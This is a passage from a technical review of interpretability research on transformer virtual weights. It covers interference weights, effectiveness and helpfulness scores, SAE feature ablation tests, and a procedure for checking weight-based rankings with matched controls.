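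They then gave a language model ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to guess which feature in each group would change the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means the correct feature always ranked first, and random guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.457 with only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and 0.381 with the addition of the later features that had the highest target-weighted attribution. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes lowered the score to 0.355. This is a modest gain in a small test. The experiment also didn't test later features ranked by weight size, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the co-activation data.

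### A transformer written out as virtual weights

The toy models were built to contain interference. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for it in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and an ungated ReLU MLP with 1,024 neurons. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a maximum context length of 1,024 tokens. Because it has no normalization or biases, every path between activation functions is a fixed product of matrices.

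The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP's neurons with more interpretable units. They computed every virtual weight between the model's inputs (tokens and positions), features and logits. A correction term adds whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so the expanded model has the same output as the original.

| Source | Target | Number of weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
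| Current token and its position | Logits | 21.0 million |
| Current token and its position | Features | 21.0 million |
| Features | Logits | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions, through an attention head | Logits | 83.9 million |
| Tokens and positions, through an attention head | Features | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions | Attention scores | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million of these weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. They cannot all vary independently. For example, the 16.8 million direct weights from tokens to logits depend on only about 2.1 million numbers in the embedding and unembedding matrices.

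### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. Let a be the vector of amounts that the weight contributes to each logit on a given token, and p the output probabilities. Then

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)], with Var_p(a) = Σ_k p_k a_k² − (Σ_k p_k a_k)²

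This is a second-order estimate of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. It is zero if the weight raises all logits equally, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a weight w affects only the logit of token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the source. The factor p_j (1 − p_j) is close to zero if the model considers token j almost impossible or almost certain. A large weight to a token that is never plausible when the source is active therefore has a low score.

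To score a weight that leads to a feature, Turner and colleagues compute how much removing the weight would change the feature's activation, and then how much that change would affect the output. They include cases where removing the weight would switch the feature on or off. A gradient-based score would be zero for any weight that keeps a feature below its threshold.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight. For a weight to the logit of token j,

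helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−s w))) + (s w if j is the correct next token, otherwise 0)]

The table applies both formulas to a few made-up cases, in nats per use of the weight.

| s w | p_j | How often token j comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +3 | 0.00001 | Never | 0.00005 | −0.00001 |
| −3 | 0.00001 | Never | 0.00005 | +0.00019 |
| +1 | 0.3 | 30 percent | 0.11 | +0.09 |
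| +1 | 0.3 | 10 percent | 0.11 | −0.11 |

A positive weight to a token that never comes next can only hurt the prediction, because the logarithm is negative whenever s w is positive. The harm is tiny if other paths already make the token very unlikely. The last two rows have the same effectiveness but opposite helpfulness. With these values, the weight helps if the token comes next in more than 21 percent of cases and otherwise hurts.

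Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens. Estimating helpfulness takes much more data because the typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its average helpfulness is close to zero. It also takes a lot of computation, except for weights that lead directly to logits. They measured helpfulness for the weights in their examples and for 7,765 weights chosen at random, using a billion tokens for the random sample.

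### Misleading and sensible weights

The clearest interference weight starts at the token "IN". In one text, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so removing this weight would lower the training loss. The weight does little damage because other paths make "utions" very unlikely. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

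Sorting the same weights by effectiveness produces a sensible list of upper-case word endings. "T" comes first, and "E", the correct continuation in this case, comes second.

For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are among the most helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. These weights lead to the Chinese full stop and to tokens that represent the first bytes of Chinese characters. The feature's most negative weights lower the logits of tokens in Latin script, such as " European".

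Another feature responds mostly to the endings of French words. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some of the most harmful weights have a substantial effect on the output, so they rank among the helpful ones.

### A feature that detects newlines

Reading useful weights one at a time can also be misleading, as a feature for newlines shows. The feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly within repeated declarations in languages such as Java and C#, and weakly active on some other whitespace tokens. However, the largest positive weights to the feature come from positions in the text, the weight from the newline token is positive but small, and the most negative weights come from whitespace tokens.

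Information about position reaches the feature both directly and through the attention heads. Turner and colleagues measured the two contributions in 271 texts and found that they nearly cancel. When one rises by 1, the other falls by 0.99 on average. Their sum is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30 percent of the amount required to activate the feature. Position therefore has little effect on the feature, even though it has the largest weights.

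The remaining input comes from earlier tokens through attention. Newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to pieces of code such as "public" and ");", which raises the feature's pre-activation by a similar amount in both cases. The direct weight from the current token then determines how much of this input is needed to activate the feature.

Suppose the feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 5, and position always adds 1. If the direct weight is 0.2 for a newline and −3 for a space, the feature needs an attention input of more than 3.8 on a newline and more than 7 on a space. In a block of declarations where the attention input is 5, the feature is active on the newlines but not on the spaces. If the attention input is 7.5, it is active on both, though more weakly on the spaces.

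The odd-looking negative weights from whitespace stop the feature from responding to every token in a block of code, and the newline needs only a small positive weight because attention supplies most of the input. Turner and colleagues found that the weights from the newline and whitespace tokens were also the most effective and helpful. Sorting by effectiveness identified the important inputs, but understanding them still required adding the direct and attention inputs and comparing the total with the threshold.

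### How much of the network is interference

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token, while guessing uniformly among all tokens would give 8.32.

| Share of weights removed | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
| --- | --- |
| 45 percent | 0.0001 |
| 70 percent | 0.011 |
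| 85 percent | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. This also held within each of the six groups of weights, except for negative weights from features to logits. The effectiveness formula may understate the importance of these weights, because a weight that suppresses a token also lowers p_j, which lowers the weight's own score. In the made-up cases above, the negative weight is much more helpful than its effectiveness score suggests.

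The comparison of effectiveness with helpfulness covered 1,111 weights from across the whole range. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. In the middle range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, and effectiveness could not be used to separate them. All of the most effective weights were helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights showed no such consistent gap in size.

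Many weights are harmful, but most of these do little harm. In the random sample, 47.6 percent of weights were helpful on average, about 40 percent were harmful, and the rest had no effect. The total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones.

Removing interference still leaves this model hard to read, because so many helpful weights remain. After removing 85 percent of the weights, about 50 million are left, which is 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1 percent, roughly the original number, performance got much worse. They estimate from the random sample that the most helpful 2.4 percent of weights, or 8 million, provide 90 percent of the total benefit, and that 13.6 percent provide 99 percent. These estimates assume that the effects of separate weights can be added together.

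They doubt that a better score would reduce the number much further, and think the choice of units is the more likely obstacle. If the model treats many tokens alike because they belong to the same language or part of speech, one weight between two such groups could replace thousands of weights between tokens. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that better scores could still help somewhat, since an ordering learned for all weights together did far better than the measures that take little compute. But they tested this ordering only on the toy model, where the right units were known.

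Using a filtered set of weights requires running the expanded model. Each virtual weight is a product of parameters that other virtual weights also use, so deleting just one from the original transformer is impossible.

### Interference weights and closed gates

An interference weight and a weight behind a closed gate can both be large yet have no effect for a given input. The weight behind the gate may still matter for other inputs, and a local Jacobian accounts for the closed gate.

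No activation function or gate acts between "IN" and the logit for "utions", so the weight gives its exact effect on the logit in every context. A Jacobian of the logit would therefore be just as large and misleading. A Jacobian of the output probabilities would be close to zero, because it includes the factor p_j (1 − p_j), but it would describe only one context. To establish that the weight serves no purpose, Turner and colleagues needed to know that "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set.

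The two problems can look the same when the target is another feature. If the target is inactive on the current token, its slope is zero, and we can't tell from a single example whether the weight is interference or just isn't needed here. Only a large sample of texts can show whether the source and target are ever active together. If the sample leaves out the contexts in which a rare but useful connection matters, the connection will look like interference.

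Turner and colleagues chose a model in which interference is easy to isolate. Larger models have normalization, gates and many more layers, and their features may be more or less crowded, so the shares of removable weights may differ. The closest evidence from a large model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the source and target features of many virtual weights were never active together across millions of tokens. This suggests interference, but nobody can tell how much of it is harmful without measuring the loss.

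The results don't justify ignoring virtual weights. Turner and colleagues say these weights are not inherently misleading, because each one describes a real part of the model's computation. Whether a weight matters depends on the inputs, and an unusual input could activate a source and make its target plausible at the same time, even if this never happened in training. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They think interference weights probably matter less for alignment than real weights do, but say this needs serious scrutiny.

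## When a weight-based score can be trusted

Liu and Deng's ablation tests of SAE features provide the best evidence that weights can predict what a direction does. The results are clear but apply to selected features under favorable conditions. In experiments on randomly chosen features, the relation was much weaker.

### Predicting a feature's effects from weights

Liu and Deng multiply a feature's decoder vector by the unembedding to predict which next tokens the feature promotes. They multiply it by the next attention layer's query matrix to predict what the feature's position attends to, and by that layer's key matrix to predict how much attention the position receives. They also multiply the feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings to see which tokens tend to activate it. They tested the first three predictions by removing features, which can't test the last one because it concerns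 what activates a feature, not what the feature does afterwards.

A feature passed the output-token test only if its ten highest-scoring tokens resembled each other in spelling and in their embeddings, and a few tokens dominated the scores. On average, 24 to 26 percent of the features in a layer passed in two Gemma-2 models, and 21 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

For the attention tests, they multiplied every feature's query vector by every feature's key vector and applied a softmax, as though all the features in the dictionary were present at once. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives over 95 percent of its attention to ten key features. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, over 25 percent of the attention of the ten query features that attend to it most.

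For each flagged feature, all three tests used the prompt that activated it most. The control was an unflagged feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. The ranges in the table cover 16 to 18 combinations of model and layer, with up to 100 pairs in each.

| Flagged feature | Effect measured | Pairs where the flagged feature had the larger effect | Size of the effect |
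| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent output tokens | Change in the logit of its top token | 88 to 100 percent | Median of 0.8 to 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for controls |
| Query specialist | Shift in one head's attention from its position | 93 to 100 percent | Median of 43 to 2,161 times the control's |
| Key hub | Change in the attention its position receives from later ones | 88 to 98 percent | Median of 9 to 37 times the control's |

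Removing a feature with coherent output tokens also changed the overall next-token probabilities. The median KL divergence was 0.02 to 0.38, compared with 0.0001 to 0.005 for controls.

### Limits of these tests

The controls may have been too weak, because the size of the change depends on a feature's activation as well as its decoder vector. Liu and Deng report matching the length of the decoder vector to within 5 percent, but they don't report matching the activation.

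That requirement excludes no features in the Gemma SAEs, because Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescaled every decoder vector to length 1 after each training step (*Gemma Scope*, 2024). *Llama Scope* (2024) describes SAEs without this constraint, and *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found lengths from 0.87 to 2.14 among 40 features from one of them. Two features with equally long vectors can still have very different activations. The flagged feature was at its peak activation on the chosen prompt, while the control only had to be active, so removing the control probably often made a smaller change.

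How much this matters depends on the test. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) reports that removing a feature from Gemma-2-2B made a median change of length 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most common tenth. This fourfold difference wouldn't explain most of the output-token result, where the median effects of flagged features and controls differ by a factor of 11 to 228. It could explain much of the smallest ratio for key hubs, which is 9. The query test uses a KL divergence, which grows with the square of small changes, so a fourfold difference in length could produce a ratio of about 16.

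The tests also measure the same effects that the weights predict. Liu and Deng chose the token and the attention head from the flagged feature's own products, and there was no particular reason to expect the control to affect either. The change in overall next-token probabilities is more informative because it doesn't depend on a chosen token, although the difference in activations could affect it too.

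Normalization is another approximation. Liu and Deng normalize each decoder vector separately, whereas the model normalizes the whole residual stream. To check this, they compared attention scores with and without the separate normalization in 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B, and found average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. However, when all the vectors have length 1, RMSNorm divides them by the same number, so the comparison tests only the effect of the learned gains. On real text, all features at a single token share a divisor, so it doesn't change their order, but it can change comparisons between tokens.

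The experiments also can't show that unflagged features are unimportant. Liu and Deng note that their method would miss a feature that acts mainly through attention layers beyond the next one. A researcher who wants to rank all the features in a layer needs a test that includes such features.

### Randomly chosen features

Noël ran a test closer to this on random samples of active features. The weight score was the spread, across the whole vocabulary, of a decoder vector's direct contributions to the logits. Noël compared the score with how much removing the feature changed the next-token probabilities, per unit of length removed. Across 1,500 measurements in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation was 0.33, so the score contains some information about which features matter but gets much of the order wrong.

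In the 26-layer model, the correlation was about 0.36 in layer 5 and 0.34 in layer 12, but only 0.03 in layer 19 and 0.15 in layer 24. One would expect the opposite, since fewer layers remain near the output to change the effect. Noël has no explanation. Like the norm ‖W_U d‖, the score gives every token equal importance, which may weaken it in general but doesn't explain why the correlation is lower in later layers.

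Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that unembedding scores predict a feature's effect on the output better in later layers. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, strongly amplified each one on the prompt "In my experience," and checked whether any of the 20 tokens with the highest unembedding scores became likely. The typical feature had almost no such effect in the first half of the network and a much larger one in the last third.

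One feature in layer 8 has several forms of "primary" as its top tokens. When Arad and colleagues amplified it, the model repeated "school", as if continuing a text after the word "primary". The weights indicated the word the feature represents, but not what the feature makes the model predict. Such a feature could still pass Liu and Deng's test, which counts a change to the logit of "primary" in either direction, even if that token remains very unlikely.

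Evidence on the sign of the score is more encouraging, at least for simple features. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to only one token in the vocabulary. Removing such a feature lowered the logit of its token in 178 of 208 layer conditions. In early layers, the removal acted mainly by disrupting later layers, so a correct sign there doesn't mean the direct path caused the effect.

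The measured effect can depend more on the prompt than on the feature. Noël measured each feature's effect at up to six of the positions where it was most active. Differences between positions accounted for 67 percent of the variance, more than differences between features and between SAEs combined. Activation strength and position in the text explained almost none of this variation. A feature's effect on one strongly activating prompt is therefore a poor estimate of its typical effect.

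### What activates a feature

Weights can also help identify what activates a feature, which is the input-side counterpart of asking what a direction does. *Circuit Insights*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, studies this in transcoders. Its WeightLens method has three steps:

1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by every token embedding and keep the tokens with unusually high scores.
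2. Multiply the encoder vector by the decoder vectors of earlier features, keep the strongest links, and add the tokens that activate those earlier features.
3. Run the model on each candidate token alone and discard the tokens that don't activate the feature.

WeightLens found tokens that passed the final check for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. For these token-based features, *Circuit Insights* compared WeightLens's descriptions with ones that a language model wrote after seeing the texts that activate each feature most. The WeightLens descriptions were generally at least as good for writing new texts that activate the feature, but the other descriptions covered more of what activates it.

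The layer-20 feature L20F8684 shows why the final check is necessary. It responds to forms of the word "all", but its top tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which the check rejects. On the prompt "The team completed all", the feature receives a contribution of 8.91 from the embedding of "all" and 8.03 from a layer-18 feature that also responds to "all". Tokens such as "Penh" may fail the check because they supply only the direct contribution from their embeddings. WeightLens can still find "all" through the layer-18 feature, whose own token weights point to it.

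The check can also reject real connections. A feature in layer 3 responds to code that uses the plotting library matplotlib, and it has a strong link from an earlier feature for words such as "plots". But "plots" alone doesn't activate the layer-3 feature, perhaps because the surrounding code is necessary.

Analyzing features like this requires real text. *Circuit Insights* introduces a second method for this, CircuitLens, which traces the earlier tokens that contribute to a feature through attention heads. One layer-12 feature activates on many different words with no obvious pattern. By tracing the contributions, the researchers found that it responds to things already mentioned in the text, often marked by words such as "the", "this" or "former". Recording activations on 24 million tokens took about five hours, and CircuitLens then took about eight GPU-hours per 1,000 features.

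### Conditions for trusting a score

The formulas for the local effect show what else has to hold for a weight score to rank directions correctly. For a small step of size a along d, an ungated MLP changes a later quantity F by approximately

a · (√n/‖x‖) · Σ_j (w_j · d) σ′(h_j) G_j

where G_j is the derivative of F with respect to neuron j's output, including the response of all later layers. The formula leaves out the part of the step that normalization removes.

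The weight reading contains only w_j · d, but the factors it omits don't have to equal 1. If later layers cancelled 40 percent of every direction's effect, for example, the ranking would stay the same. The score fails when the omitted factors differ between directions or change too much between texts. The table gives a way to check each condition on tokens where the direction is active.

| Condition | Measurement | Evidence of a violation |
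| --- | --- | --- |
| The next layer responds almost linearly over the whole step | Remove half of the direction's contribution, then all of it | Full removal has much more or much less than twice the effect |
| Slopes and gate signs are stable | Record the slopes, or the gate and up readings, of the neurons with the largest products | Many slopes are near zero, or the readings often change sign |
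| Normalization is steady | Record the length of the residual stream, and repeat the removal with the divisor frozen | Lengths vary several-fold, or freezing changes the result |
| The source and target are active together | Count how often the target is active, or close enough to its threshold for the step to activate it | This rarely happens |
| Later layers compensate little | Compare the total effect with the direct effect, holding later layers fixed | The total effect is much smaller or has the opposite sign |

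The first measurement is not enough on its own. If the relevant neurons are far below their thresholds, removing half or all of the contribution has no effect, so the response is perfectly linear even though the weight score is wrong. Measuring the slopes would detect this error. Farnik and colleagues found 97.7 percent agreement between derivatives and larger changes, which suggests that the first condition can hold well across one MLP, at least for features that are already active.

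For a direction that acts through attention, softmax competition replaces the activation slopes, so a researcher should record the attention weights and the scores of competing positions. If the target is a token's logit, the fourth condition is whether the token is ever plausible when the source is active. In Turner and colleagues' pruning experiment, choosing weights by their estimated effect on real text did much less damage than choosing them by size, which shows the value of such data.

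Compensation can depend on the SAE as well as the model. With SAEs from the Llama Scope collection, Cho and colleagues found that after they removed a token's feature, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98 percent of the time. Other features can also carry similar information. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), removing a GPT-2 feature for one name lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.67 logits on prompts where that name was the answer. Removing 15 such features together lowered the average preference only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits. The drop was small partly because each feature matters only for its own name, but accuracy also stayed at 98.4 percent, so the model had other ways to find the answer.

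These conditions are easiest to meet for a late feature's effect on the logit of one plausible token, because the direct path has no activation function and few layers remain to compensate. In Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng found their largest logit changes in layer 40 of 42. But Noël found low correlations near the output, so not every weight score is reliable there. The weights can predict which token a late feature promotes without measuring how much the feature matters overall.

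### A checking procedure

A researcher with thousands of candidate directions can't ablate all of them in many contexts, but can use weights to rank them and then test a sample:

1. **Score the candidates by their weights.** Fold the normalization gains into the input weights, and include the output weights so that rescaling a neuron doesn't change the score.
2. **Reweight the scores using data.** Run the model on ordinary text and record the activations, slopes and stream lengths wherever each direction is active. Multiply each neuron's product by its average slope, add up the neurons, multiply by the direction's typical activation and divide by the typical stream length. In a gated MLP, multiply the product with the gate weights by the average of SiLU′(g) u, and the product with the up weights by the average of SiLU(g).
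3. **Ablate a sample.** Choose directions from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. Remove each at its natural size in several contexts, drawn at random from all those where it is active.
4. **Run matched controls.** At the same positions, remove another active feature whose decoder vector times activation has the same length, or subtract a random direction scaled to that length.
5. **Report the results.** Give the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects, the share of contexts with the predicted sign, and the effects of the controls. State how many contexts the test used and how the researcher chose them.

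Some direct evidence supports using local slopes to improve a selection. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies a direction found in a language model by a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Removing the whole direction changed the model's behavior on 18.1 percent of statements. Removing the 16 SAE features most closely aligned with the direction changed behavior on 6.8 percent, while removing 16 features that were aligned with it and also had large gradients changed behavior on 12.1 percent. This comparison only partly tests the second step, because the first selection used alignment with the probe rather than the next layer's weights.

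Effects with opposite signs can cancel in these averages, so a researcher should also average the absolute value of the local effect. If that average is much larger than the magnitude of the signed average, a single signed score can't describe the direction well.

The sample in the third step has to be fairly large and include low-scoring directions, so that it can include directions with large effects but low scores. Noël notes that a rank correlation of 0.3 from 300 features has a 95 percent interval of about ±0.1. With 100 features, the interval would be nearly twice as wide. A few features can also dominate an average. In nine Gemma SAEs, the 5 percent of features with the largest effects accounted for 36 to 73 percent of the total.

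Controls need the same length because a larger step usually has a larger effect. In one of Noël's comparisons, rarely active features from a trained SAE had 0.68 times the effect of similar features from a random dictionary. For the same features and texts, dividing each effect by the length of the removed vector raised the ratio to 1.69.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher wants to know how five directions affect the logit of one token through the next MLP, whose neurons are ReLUs. Assume the residual stream vector has the same length in every context. The weight score is the composed product for that token, and the reweighted score is the weight score times the typical activation and the average slope. The measured effect is the logit with the direction minus the logit after removing it, averaged over 20 random contexts where the direction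 is active.

| Direction | Weight score | Typical activation | Average slope | Reweighted score | Measured effect | Contexts with the predicted sign | Average size of control effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 of 20 | 0.20 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.40 | 2.10 | 20 of 20 | 0.15 |
| C | 1.0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.70 | 20 of 20 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.6 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 19 of 20 | 0.10 |
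| E | −0.4 | 2 | 0.9 | −0.72 | −0.60 | 18 of 20 | 0.10 |

A ranks first by the size of its weight score but last by the size of its measured effect. The other four directions stay in the same order, so this one error reduces the rank correlation from 1 to 0. The reweighted scores have a rank correlation of 1 with the measured effects because they include A's low average slope.

Suppose A acts through a single neuron that is inactive in 19 of the 20 contexts and has an output of 5 in the other. Removing A lowers the neuron's pre-activation by 6, so its output falls from 5 to zero. The average effect over all 20 contexts is 5/20, or 0.25, hardly more than the control's.

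If this context were also the one that activates A most, a test on it alone would give an effect of 5, more than twice B's average, and would appear to confirm the weight ranking. The random contexts show that B usually matters more but that A can have a large effect. A researcher looking for the direction with the largest typical effect should choose B, while one who wants to rule out rare but large effects should look for more contexts in which A's neuron is active.
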